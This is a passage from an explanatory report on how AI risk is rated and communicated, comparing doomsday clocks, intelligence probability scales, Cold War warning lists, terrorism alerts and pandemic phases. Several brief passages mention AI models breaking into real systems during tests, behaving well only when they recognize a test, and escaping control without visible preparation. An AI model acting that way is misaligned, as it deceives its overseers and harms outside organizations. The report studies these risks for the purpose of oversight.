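This defense works for the clocks as symbols, because millions of people who will never read a risk assessment understand a hand near midnight. The boards can also move a clock back, as the Bulletin has done eight times, so its Clock isn't just a permanent alarm. But a doctor can learn from earlier patients how often a given X-ray led to a given illness, and the boards have no earlier civilizations to compare with ours. IMD's approach is also less rigorous in one respect than the probabilities that well-known researchers give for an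 AI catastrophe, although IMD presents it as more rigorous. An estimate of 10% could be too high or too low, but it is hard to say what would make "18 minutes" wrong.

A clock meant to change behavior is also harder to use as a measuring instrument, because its warnings can alter the danger it measures. The Conversation's *Doomsday Clock moves closer to midnight* notes that human threats respond to prophecies about them, including the Clock's. If a warning frightens governments into signing a treaty that reduces the danger, the warning may look exaggerated afterwards.

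### A rating that updates itself

The Bulletin's board sets its Clock once a year, but software could update a risk rating much more often. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a system that monitors a single AI product while people use it. The system predicts how the product will behave, measures how far its actual behavior differs, and identifies whether the data, the hardware or the model is the most likely source of the difference. It keeps a risk rating for each of the three and updates them as new evidence comes in. If a component's rating gets too high, the system can restrict or replace that component.

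Unlike the clocks, Banerjee and Raju's proposal starts by defining what it is meant to measure, which is expected harm. They treat the total as roughly the sum of the harm from data, hardware and model, and give each a budget. They acknowledge that this division is a practical one, and that behavior alone may not reveal which component caused a problem.

Their test for acceptable risk compares the sum of the component ratings with the sum of the component budgets, so a low rating on one component can offset a high rating on another, as in the government's index. Suppose each of three components has a budget of 2, for a total of 6. Data and hardware are rated 1 each and the model is rated 4. The system passes because 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, although the model has used twice its budget. A separate limit for each component would catch this.

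The ratings also need calibration before anyone can read them as amounts of risk. Banerjee and Raju say someone must specify how harmful each outcome is, and how much risk is acceptable, in the setting where the product operates. A company whose chatbot handles refunds could compare past ratings with the money it lost through mistakes, and adjust the scale until a rating of 4 corresponded to twice the losses of a rating of 2. There are no losses to compare for a catastrophe that has never happened, so the rating could rise and fall without anyone knowing how much harm it represented.

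## What can be learned from the probability language of intelligence services?

Intelligence analysts have long had to describe risks they can't calculate, such as the chance of an invasion, to readers who want a short answer. For years they used words that conveyed the size of a risk no more precisely than "18 minutes to midnight" does. The American and British services now define their probability terms with numerical ranges, and psychologists have tested how well readers understand those terms.

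### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies concluded in a joint estimate that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". The US analyst Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a senior State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent answered that he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This surprised the official, who had assumed much lower odds, as had his colleagues. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed to the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

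This confusion also affects statements about direction, as a follow-up estimate shows. The estimate reported that the Soviet satellite states were still preparing to attack and could now do so with less warning, though there was no new evidence that they had decided to. These developments gave "added emphasis" to the earlier conclusion. A reader couldn't tell whether the odds had risen or the analysts had only become surer of the same odds, and the board had never agreed on what the odds were.

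Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the vocabulary. They began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that the evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. So they started again from the numbers and kept five phrases:

- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
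- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

Sherman Kent's 1964 essay "Words of Estimative Probability" reserves "possible" for important events that are neither certain nor impossible, but whose odds nobody can estimate. Analysts were never to strengthen or weaken the word with an adjective. AI companies make the same kind of statement when they announce that they "could not rule out" a dangerous ability in a new model. Such a statement gives a reason to prepare, but no odds. Calling the ability a "serious possibility" would hint at odds that the testers don't have.

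Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that artificial definitions gave language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully analysts chose their words. Kent admitted this and gave up on an official vocabulary. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey published alongside Kent's essay, Wark found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" but much disagreement about other terms. According to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented in January 1976 with printing percentages in two of its main report series.

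### The American and British scales

The US and the UK now both have official scales for expressing probability. The American scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Intelligence Community Directive 203, from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British scale, called the "probability yardstick".

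| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
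| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The British guidance prefers words because a figure such as 55% could make a judgment look more precise than it is. But the same word can cover different ranges in the two countries, so an event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The British term also breaks Kent's rule about adjectives, although its number range removes most of the harm.

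These scales suit wars and elections better than AI catastrophes. The superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 is too low for any term on the American scale. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of people who disagree about AI risk, the concerned group's 20% would be "highly unlikely" in British terms and the skeptical group's 0.12% a "remote chance". These terms are next to each other on the scale, though the estimates differ by a factor of more than 160. A risk could also grow 40-fold, from 0.1% to 4%, and still be a "remote chance".

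### How likely, and how sure

Analysts in both countries state the likelihood of an event separately from their confidence in that estimate, which depends on the evidence and reasoning behind it. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The same analyst might give a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election in a country they barely know, but with low confidence, because one good poll could move the estimate to 20% or 80%.

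British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the quality of their information, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The UK government notes that readers can also use the rating to judge how easily an assessment could change.

ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high" and "attack". Kent noticed a similar problem with "we believe it is likely". If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, a literal reader could multiply them and get 56%.

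Analysts haven't always explained what they mean by confidence. The National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction among those that didn't explain their confidence language. That flawed estimate preceded the Iraq War, and in 2004 Congress required reviews of whether analysts properly express their uncertainty.

AI evaluators also need to distinguish likelihood from confidence. In the language of the intelligence services, METR judged with limited confidence that the likelihood of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low. If METR reached the same estimate next year with better evidence, its confidence would rise. Someone who read only that METR was "more confident about the risk" might think the danger had grown.

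### How readers interpret the words

Official definitions of probability terms are of little use if readers ignore them. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, compares readers' interpretations with the definitions used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which "very likely" means a chance above 90%. Almost 11,000 people in 24 countries read eight sentences from IPCC reports, in 17 languages, and estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University. In every sample, estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

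These readers had the IPCC's table of definitions in front of them. A second group saw the range beside the word each time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) shows that this raised the share of answers inside the official range from about 16% to 32% for "very unlikely", and from about 19% to 37% for "very likely".

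Printing the number beside the word roughly doubled correct readings of the extreme terms, but more than 60% of answers were still wrong. Many people gave a lower number even after reading "greater than 90%". Some may have given their own opinion about the climate instead of working out what the IPCC meant.

Another solution is to change the definitions to match how people use the words. Ho, Budescu and two others (2017) built new scales from readers' usage, and people understood these better than the official scales in both climate science and intelligence. For the climate terms, Budescu reports that around 40% of answers matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Part of this gain is probably automatic, because the IPCC's ranges for the extreme terms are narrow and a wider range includes more answers. If "very likely" covered everything above 70%, more readers would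 understand it correctly, but they would learn less from it.

It may be simpler to drop the probability words and give only numbers. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) analyzed the answers of 1,202 people, recruited in the US and Canada, who read an invented intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians. The report gave the chance that half of them would survive (or die) as a word, a range of numbers, or both. It used NATO's definitions, in which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. People understood the numbers better than the word on all three measures, and adding the word to the numbers gave no further benefit. The experiment used only one scenario, but it suggests that when the two appear together, readers' understanding comes from the numbers.

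Probability words also affect readers in ways that their definitions don't capture. The Norwegian psychologist Teigen (2025) describes an experiment in which one forecaster says it is "possible" that the oil price will reach $20 in October, and another says it is "not quite certain". Two-thirds of people thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. Another group imagined that the price had reached $20, and two-thirds of them thought the first forecaster had been more right. "Possible" draws attention to the event happening and "not quite certain" to its not happening, whatever probability the forecaster has in mind.

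AI companies face this choice of wording whenever their tests are inconclusive. Anthropic's phrase "could not rule out" points toward danger, while OpenAI's remark that it had no "definitive evidence" points away from it. A reader comparing them could easily think the two companies got very different results.

This slant can work as advice. In experiments reported in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), words conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly. The slant can also be deliberate. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) found that people use vague language strategically when they want to persuade. That is a good reason to ask a company for numbers when it describes its own product's risk as "low".

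### When a probability has moved

ODNI's directive also requires analysts to explain how a major judgment differs from what they published before, and whether new information or different reasoning led to the change. The same rule would be useful for AI forecasters, since a panel's estimate of risk can rise just because its members have corrected an old mistake.

However, people can misread a reported change even when they know the current probability. They tend to expect an estimate that has risen to keep rising, and one that has fallen to keep falling. The psychologists Hohle and Teigen call this the trend effect in *When probabilities change* (2018).

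In an early experiment, 62 students in Oslo read about a climate scientist who put the chance of about 3°C of warming by 2100 at 70%. Some learned that her earlier estimate had been 60%, and others that it had been 80%. When they guessed her next estimate, the first group averaged 75% and the second 62%. But if the scientist had expected her estimate to move to 75%, she should have said 75% already.

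The students might have reasoned that human experts change their minds too slowly, in which case a rise would predict another rise. A second experiment tested this with 243 American participants, some of whom read that the estimates came from a computer model. About 68% of them still expected the trend to continue, compared with 73% of those who read about a human expert.

The effect also appears with color-coded warnings, which resemble the warning levels for AI. In another experiment, students compared mountains with the same "yellow" landslide risk. About two-thirds thought that people living below a mountain that had gone from green to yellow would worry more than people below one that had gone from red to yellow. The students had to rank the mountains, with no option for a tie, but without a trend effect their choices should have split about evenly.

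An experiment used invented earthquake forecasts to test how people respond to the direction and level of a risk. The risk in one city had risen from 20% to 35%, and in another it had fallen from 60% to 45%. People who read about only one city were about equally worried whichever city it was, although the second city's risk was higher. People who saw both cities side by side expected to worry less in the first city, where the risk was lower but rising. A reader who sees a single AI indicator going up is like the people who read about only one city, but often doesn't know the current level of risk either.

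Hohle and Teigen found that the trend effect persisted when people thought about the reasons for the revision, and when the two estimates came from different experts. It disappeared when people saw an earlier estimate that broke the pattern, such as 70%, then 60%, then 70%. Publishing a longer history is therefore an easy way to counter the effect for an indicator that goes up and down. It won't help if the indicator has risen steadily, as many measures of AI ability have.

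Revising a probability may also change how people act. The University of Toronto's *What’s the likelihood of THAT happening?* describes ten studies by Sam Maglio and his co-author Polman. They found that an event felt closer and more likely when its probability had risen to a given figure than when it had fallen to the same figure. At a farmers' market, they offered people a choice between a free bottle of expensive wine with a 15% risk of being spoiled and a free cheaper bottle with no risk. People were more willing to take the expensive bottle if its risk had fallen from 20% than if it had risen from 10%.

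The evidence for this feeling of closeness is weaker than the evidence that people expect trends to continue. Vrablicz (2021), in *What are the Odds?*, a master's thesis from Vienna, noted that nobody had replicated Maglio and Polman's work. She told 106 people about everyday events, such as a friend's visit, whose probability had risen from 90% to 95% or fallen from 100% to 95%. On a seven-point scale of distance, the averages were 3.18 and 3.19, so the direction made no difference. This doesn't refute the original findings, because her test differed from the earlier ones and used smaller changes to events that were nearly certain anyway. But the *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) also repeated 20 published studies of the theory of psychological distance that Vrablicz drew on, using larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate.

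Many experiments with Norwegian students and American adults have found that people expect trends to continue, though most of these experiments come from the same research group. The European Food Safety Authority discusses the effect in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*.

### Levels tied to numbers and levels tied to events

Estimative words and AI warning levels are both ordered scales, but they change for different reasons. An analyst replaces "unlikely" with "likely" when their probability for a stated event rises. The warning level for loss of control goes from 2 to 3 when someone observes, for example, consistent incidents across several products.

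As a result, a change in estimative words shows roughly how much the probability has changed. On the American scale, a change from "unlikely" to "likely" means a rise of at least 10 percentage points, from 45% or less to 55% or more. A change from Level 2 to Level 3 has no such minimum. Readers can also check the analysts' accuracy, because between 55% and 80% of the events they call "likely" should happen. Nobody can check a warning level this way, because it doesn't predict how often anything will happen.

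People can agree on a warning level tied to events even when they disagree about the chance of a catastrophe. However, the level and the probability can move separately. If a company secretly weakened its safeguards, an analyst who found out should raise their estimate at once, but the warning level would stay the same until something went wrong.

Some official scales do attach numbers to levels of danger. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes how the UK government scores the likelihood of national emergencies from 1 to 5. For accidents and severe weather, officials estimate the percentage chance of a reasonable worst-case scenario within five years and convert it to a score. For deliberate attacks, they use the probability yardstick and a period of two years. AI warning levels could likewise represent the likelihood of a stated scenario within a stated period for events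 such as another break-in during testing. For a permanent loss of control, choosing the numbers would reopen the dispute that the levels were meant to avoid.

### One statement, rewritten

Suppose a newsletter warned in December 2026 of "a serious and growing possibility that AI models will attack real companies during tests". Readers could take "serious" to mean anything from 20% to 80%, as Kent's colleagues did, and "growing" could describe the danger, the evidence or the news coverage. A group of analysts might rewrite the warning as follows, with invented figures:

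> There is a 55–80% chance that an AI model will break into an outside organization's systems during a test between January and June 2027. We have moderate confidence in this estimate, because developers have described past break-ins in detail but few have published how many tests they run. In June 2026 we put the chance for the following six months at 20–45%. We have raised our estimate because cases disclosed since July showed that such break-ins were already more common than we thought. We think the risk itself has fallen since the summer, because developers have tightened the controls on their tests.

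The last paragraph distinguishes a change in the analysts' estimate from a change in the danger itself, since "growing" could refer to either. The analysts raised their estimate because they learned that the danger had been greater than they thought, even though it has now fallen because developers responded. Similarly, a doctor may discover that a patient's infection was worse than it first looked on the same day that the antibiotics start to work.

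The statement gives the current probability before explaining the change, which should make readers less likely to assume that the estimate will keep rising. Readers who think 55–80% is far too high can still check whether they already knew about the disclosed cases and whether the new controls are likely to work, then raise or lower their own estimates accordingly.

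## How well have war-warning lists and public alert levels worked?

During the Cold War, American analysts listed the steps the Soviet Union would have to take before attacking, and checked every week whether it was taking them. Governments later created public alert levels that reduce this kind of monitoring to a single color, word or number. The lists worked well for collecting warning signs, but they didn't stop people from interpreting the signs to fit what they already believed. The public levels often changed only after an attack or an arrest, and people misunderstood what the levels measured.

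### How analysts drew up a list

In a secret 1959 article, *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, Thomas Patton defined an indicator as a major action the Soviets would have to take before they were ready for war. Analysts planned to start with a general list of such actions and then write detailed lists for subjects such as civil defense and military medicine. Other lists were for particular observers, such as embassy staff in Moscow, who might notice closed subway stations and fire engines missing from their usual places. Those signs could confirm a suspicion that the city was preparing for an attack. The last lists named the military units to watch most closely, such as an air transport unit suspected of carrying nuclear weapons to bases.

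According to Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), some items on war-warning lists were logical necessities, since every army has to supply its troops and order them to attack. Others came from what analysts knew of an enemy's military doctrine, and equally valuable ones came from watching that enemy prepare for a real war. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, analysts refined their lists using what they had learned about how the Soviets mobilize.

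Each week, the staff of the National Indications Center in Washington searched incoming reports for anything that matched the lists. On Wednesday, senior officers from the main intelligence agencies met as the Watch Committee, argued over the evidence for two or three hours and drafted a conclusion. The printed version reached the government on Friday. In a crisis, the committee could get a conclusion to the White House in under an hour.

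Analysts looked for patterns more than single events. If several reports fitted an early stage of preparation, they used the lists to judge what should come next and asked people in the field to look for it. Their warnings could also grow stronger in stages. Patton describes a first warning that expresses only unease, a second that says war may be close if certain further things happen, and a third that says an attack is coming.

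### Why Grabo did not count signs

Grabo, who worked for the Watch Committee throughout its existence from 1950 to 1975, wrote that ticking off items on a list "has never produced warning, and it never will". Even in a major crisis, a country takes only a small fraction of the actions on a long list, and intelligence services see only a fraction of those. A low count may therefore mean that little is happening or that analysts are missing most of the activity.

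The count also doesn't show how close an attack is. Analysts once sorted indicators into long-range, medium-range and short-range preparations, as Patton did. They later mostly gave this up because real preparations didn't follow that timetable. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May, more than three months earlier. Before crushing the Hungarian revolt in 1956, the Soviets completed all their preparations in a few days.

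Grabo's most important point for anyone tracking the direction of a risk is that new signs may become rarer just before an attack. Once an army is in position, it has little left to do, so analysts sometimes ran out of fresh signs ten days or two weeks before the fighting began. A weekly report containing only new information could then make the danger seem to be falling. Grabo recommended keeping a chronology of everything that might matter, ordered by when each event happened rather than when analysts heard about it.

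Grabo compared warning signs to testimony in court, which a judge and jury still have to interpret. She wanted the people interpreting them to have read all the evidence, and she warned against deciding by majority, because in past crises the most accurate view had often belonged to a minority within each agency.

Some of her colleagues hoped to make the judgment more systematic. In *A Study in Indications Methodology*, Diane Ramsey and Mark Boerner took 28 of the 123 indicators on the center's list and asked five experts to score, from −2 to +2, how strongly each indicator supported each of seven possible explanations. These ranged from a surprise attack on the US to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. The experts agreed closely on many indicators and hardly at all on others, partly because they had understood the explanations differently.

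Even a dramatic indicator doesn't help distinguish a surprise attack from a limited war if it scores +1.5 for both. But the scores were experts' opinions, and there had been no Soviet attack on the US to test them against.

A correct warning can also fail because nobody acts on it. Grabo describes how, in mid-November 1950, a US intelligence committee gave substantial warning of major Chinese intervention in the Korean War. The Chinese offensive began about ten days later, but nobody had ordered the US and allied forces to stop advancing or to prepare defenses. She counts this as a failure of warning, because the purpose of warning is to get someone to act.

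### October 1973: signs seen and explained away

On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which had occupied Egyptian and Syrian land since 1967. About 80% of Israel's army were reservists, so its defense plan relied on at least two days' warning from military intelligence. The government got only a few hours' warning, and the war killed 2,656 Israelis.

Israel did not lack signs. Brookings' *Enigma* describes what its intelligence officers knew and how senior officials explained it.

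| Sign | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|
| Egypt called up reserves and moved ammunition to the Suez Canal | An exercise, due to end on October 7 |
| Syria had 850 tanks near the front, up from 250 in May, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from 2 | Syria feared an Israeli attack after losing an air battle in September |
| King Hussein of Jordan secretly warned Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, that war was coming | Too vague, and probably guesswork |
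| The Soviet Union flew its diplomats' and advisers' families out of both countries | Some concern, but no change in the estimate |

The explanations came from a theory that Israelis called "the concept". According to it, Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range bombers and missiles that could reach Israeli cities, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The theory was based on good information from a spy close to Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat. But Sadat then settled for a smaller attack that needed fewer weapons, and the spy reported that Sadat's thinking was changing. In August, the Soviets supplied some of the missiles anyway. The theory no longer gave a reason to expect peace, but military intelligence kept relying on it.

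The day before the attack, military intelligence issued a review that listed many signs of war preparation but concluded, in its fortieth paragraph, that the probability of war was low. The leaders who read the review didn't know that five of the six senior analysts who studied Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely.

The Israelis correctly saw that the danger was rising. Syrian tanks near the front had more than tripled in under six months, and nobody disputed the photographs. But officials misjudged the level of risk, which they had fixed at "low" before they looked at the change. A rise in an indicator won't prompt action if the people reading it are sure the risk started near zero.

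Most of the signs were also weak evidence, because Egypt had deliberately made its preparations look like an exercise. An exercise requires many of the same movements as an attack, so seeing them barely changes the odds of an attack rather than an exercise. Of 4,000 captured Egyptian soldiers whom Israel surveyed, only one had known on October 3 that war would begin on the 6th. The evacuation of Soviet families deserved more weight than another hundred tanks at the canal, because an exercise is no reason to fly families out of the country.

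False alarms had made the signs easier to dismiss. In April, the spy had warned of war in mid-May. Military intelligence disagreed, and no war came. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) notes that Sadat had also repeatedly threatened war over the previous two years, so it was reasonable to see his latest threats as a bargaining tactic. A postwar US review called the available intelligence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate", but American analysts had reached the same wrong conclusion as the Israelis. Even the Watch Committee, reporting on October 4, did not expect war, according to the US National Security Agency's account, which the Jewish Virtual Library published as *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*.

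The failure was partial. After King Hussein's warning, Israel's defense minister sent some reinforcements to the Golan Heights, even though he thought war unlikely, and Brookings credits this with saving the defense there. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that warnings should be judged on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. On that view, Israel benefited slightly from a warning its leaders mostly didn't believe, because sending a few tanks was easy enough to do anyway.

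### RYAN: a list that started from the fear

The Soviet Union had the opposite problem. In 1981 the KGB began Project RYAN, named after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, uses East German secret police files to show how it worked. A 1984 catalog listed 292 indicators of a surprise attack by the West, covering politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defense and the economy. KGB officers were told to watch the White House parking lot and, in other instructions, to check how much blood was in blood banks and look for the mass slaughter of cattle.

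Some of the watchers' work was sensible, such as identifying the aircraft from which a US president would command a nuclear war. But other indicators were copied from how the Soviet bloc itself would prepare for war, or from an age when countries needed weeks to mobilize. About a third of US nuclear forces were always on alert and could be launched without any of these preparations.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, described a vicious circle. Moscow required officers abroad to report alarming information even if they doubted it, then became alarmed by their reports and asked for more. The number of reports therefore reflected both Moscow's requests and Western actions.

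In 1986 the East Germans reported that they had "covered" 226 of the 292 indicators, or 77%. This may only mean that someone was watching for those signs, and it isn't a count of how many they had seen. The surviving files don't show that anyone ranked or weighted the indicators, or set a number of positive signs that would mean an attack was coming.

The KGB also had a computer model, VRYAN, that did use weights. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes a US government report as saying that the model drew on more than 40,000 weighted elements. That report, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), explains that the model measured Soviet strength relative to the United States and was meant to warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak that attacking first might be justified.

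An index of relative strength is a poor guide to whether the other side plans to attack. A stagnating Soviet economy would have made the model show a growing danger even if the US had done nothing new. In 1959, Patton was wary of a similar idea, a proposed machine that would give a "temperature" reading for the risk of war. He thought its inputs would be uncertain and their weights even more so, though he didn't rule out the idea forever.

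In November 1983, NATO practiced releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The Board reports that the Soviets put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, which they had previously done only in real crises. It concludes that Soviet leaders really believed the chance of an American first strike was growing.

It is much less certain how close this came to war and what part RYAN played. Historians have no RYAN report from November 1983, and the 292-item catalog dates from a year later. Yuri Andropov, who started the project, privately told an East German minister in 1981 that the US was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, judged the Soviet fears broadly genuine in a 1997 study published by the CIA. He still thinks so after seeing the East German files, but now describes the leaders as nervous "but not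 to the point of shaking in their boots".

American analysts repeated the Israeli mistake. In 1984 they told the president that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war and that statements to the contrary were propaganda. The Board criticized them for explaining away the facts that didn't fit. It wanted analysts to state how likely each plausible explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984, propaganda might reasonably have seemed the most likely explanation. But if the Soviet leaders were in fact frightened, treating them as if they were bluffing could have led to nuclear war, a much greater harm than would have come from taking a bluff seriously.

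RYAN also continued after it had lost its purpose, with monthly reports until at least April 1989. A September 1987 report described the elimination of nuclear missiles under a heading about signs of a sudden nuclear attack.

### One color for a whole country

War-warning lists were secret documents read by experts. In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced a public terrorism scale with five colors, from green (low) to red (severe). The national level started at yellow, the middle color, and never went lower.

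Officials raised the level to orange nationwide five times, all between September 2002 and December 2003. They then raised it three more times for particular places or industries. In August 2006, after British police arrested people planning to blow up airliners, flights from Britain to the US went to red for three days. All other commercial flights went to orange and stayed there until the government abolished the system in 2011. Airports announced a "high" threat over loudspeakers for more than four years, although travelers could do nothing with the information.

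Nobody could say exactly what a color in the U.S. terrorism alert system meant, because officials were supposed to combine how credible, specific and imminent a threat was, and how serious its consequences would be, into one level. A vague report of a huge attack and a detailed report of a small one could both lead to an orange alert. Tom Ridge, the first homeland security secretary, later wrote that colleagues had pressed for a higher level just before the 2004 election, and that he had wondered whether their reasons were political. A 2009 review panel found that the public was at best indifferent to the system.

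It is hard to say whether the orange alerts were false alarms. No major attack followed them, but the extra police may have discouraged one. The replacement system, introduced in April 2011, required each alert to describe a particular threat and carry an expiry date. Alerts could no longer continue indefinitely, but the government set the threshold so high that it issued none in the first four years. In December 2015 it added "bulletins" for more general threats, which brought back some of the vagueness the new system was meant to remove.

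Britain's scale has clearer definitions. Since 2019, "substantial" has meant that an attack is likely, "severe" that it is highly likely, and "critical" that it is highly likely in the near future. A center of intelligence and police experts sets the level for international terrorism independently of ministers, which makes the level harder to use for political purposes.

However, only the top level's definition includes a time period. The government's probability yardstick defines "likely" as 55–75%. A 60% chance of an attack each year would mean attacks in most years, while a 60% chance each week would mean attacks in about 31 weeks of every year. The definitions also don't specify the size of the attack, so a stabbing and a bomb on a train both count.

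The government first published the level in August 2006. Between then and February 2022, it reached critical four times, each time after an attack or the discovery of a plot, and came back down within five days. The critical level therefore mostly reflected a danger people had just seen on the news. The level never fell below substantial in those years.

Officials have reason to be careful about lowering a threat level, because they will have to explain the decision if an attack follows and are rarely blamed for keeping the level too high. In May 2005, experts lowered Britain's threat level, which was not yet public. Six weeks later, suicide bombers killed 52 people in London.

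### A scale of spread that people read as a scale of harm

The World Health Organization's pandemic phases had precise definitions, but people still misread them. In the 2009 version, phase 5 meant that a new flu virus was spreading in communities in at least two countries in one region. Phase 6, the highest, meant that it was also spreading in communities in at least one country in another region. The definitions did not take into account how many people the virus killed.

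During the swine flu outbreak, WHO moved to phase 4 on April 27, 2009, phase 5 two days later and phase 6 on June 11. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, described the pandemic as moderate in severity when she announced phase 6. But the highest level of a scale looks like an announcement of the worst case. WHO's declaration of a pandemic also triggered some governments' contracts to buy vaccine.

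Most cases turned out to be mild, and critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger, or even of helping vaccine companies. Researchers later estimated that the virus killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, roughly as many as seasonal flu kills in a year, though the victims were much younger. A review committee found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it criticized the phases as needlessly complex and WHO for having no consistent measure of severity. In 2013 WHO adopted simpler phases and advised countries to base their actions on their own risk assessments.

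WHO's phases correctly showed the direction of change, since the virus was spreading to more of the world. But people used this measure of spread to judge harm. A separate severity scale, published beside the phases from the start, would have made that mistake less likely.

### Which of these problems apply to AI?

AI capability thresholds can cause almost the same confusion as WHO's phases. OpenAI calls its thresholds "High" and "Critical", which refer to what a model can do, but a reader could easily think they describe how much danger the public is in. As with the flu virus, a second measure would help, such as how well the safeguards held up in tests.

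AI warning levels will probably be hard to lower too. A safety institute that lowered its level a month before a serious incident would face the same questions as the British experts in 2005. An expiry date, as in the American system, would work well here because someone would have to justify keeping the level high. The wait for the first American alert suggests that AI warning systems also need a level for ordinary, less specific dangers.

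Alarms about AI could lose their force as the orange alerts did, especially if companies repeatedly announce that they "could not rule out" a dangerous ability and nothing visible follows. A company that found real danger would then have no stronger warning to give. Patton's three strengths of warning would avoid this, as long as companies used the last one only when they were convinced of the danger.

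Comparisons of American and Chinese AI may have a parallel in RYAN's computer model. A government that tracks its lead over a rival may treat a shrinking lead as a growing threat, even if the rival has no hostile plans, and may cut back on safety testing to stay ahead. There is no evidence so far that an index has had this effect on AI policy, but any index should keep a country's relative position separate from the risk that AI poses.

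Developers can test an AI model for deception in ways that Israel couldn't test Egypt. Egypt's leaders hid their plan from almost their entire army, and Israeli analysts couldn't rerun October 1973 without the exercise to see what that army would do. An AI model may also behave well when it recognizes a test, but its developers can run the same model thousands of times under different conditions and examine how it works inside. Anthropic did part of this when it replayed its model's attack on real systems, this time giving the model stronger hints that the systems were real. Outsiders watching an AI company are closer to the Israelis' position, since they see only what the company releases.

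Warning lists for AI have a much weaker basis. Grabo's analysts could draw on centuries of wars and on the enemy's own recent invasions. People who write warning signs for a permanent loss of control have no completed case to learn from, so they must rely mainly on logic and on smaller incidents. They also can't assume that the danger requires slow, visible preparation, as when an army moves tanks and ammunition before it attacks, because an AI system that already has access to important computers might not need any. Patton saw the start of this problem in 1959, when long-range missiles were reducing both the time between a decision to attack and the attack, and the number of visible preparations.

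## How accurate are early-warning indicators in finance, nuclear power, medicine and ecology?

War warnings are hard to grade because wars are rare and a government that reacts to a warning may prevent the attack. Economists, engineers, doctors and ecologists have tested their indicators more thoroughly. Some of these correctly show that a risk has risen, even though nothing happens after most alarms.

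### Why most alarms about rare events are false

The hit rate of an indicator is the share of crises it warns of. Its false-alarm rate is the share of calm periods in which it gives a warning anyway. Suppose a country has a 1% chance of a crisis each year, and an indicator has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Over 1,000 years, the expected numbers are:

| | Crisis years | Calm years | All years |
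|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| No alarm | 2 | 891 | 893 |

A crisis follows only 8 of the 107 alarms, or about 7%, even though the indicator catches 80% of crises. Calm years are so common that false alarms in 10% of them far outnumber the correct alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8%.

The indicator is still useful because a crisis is about 33 times as likely in a year with an alarm as in a year without one. A $1 billion precaution that would prevent a $100 billion crisis is worth taking after every alarm, even though the money will be wasted 93% of the time.

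The likelihood ratio of an alarm is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Here it is 8, whether crises are common or rare. But measuring the hit rate requires past crises. If an indicator caught four of five past crises, its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

### Currency and banking crises

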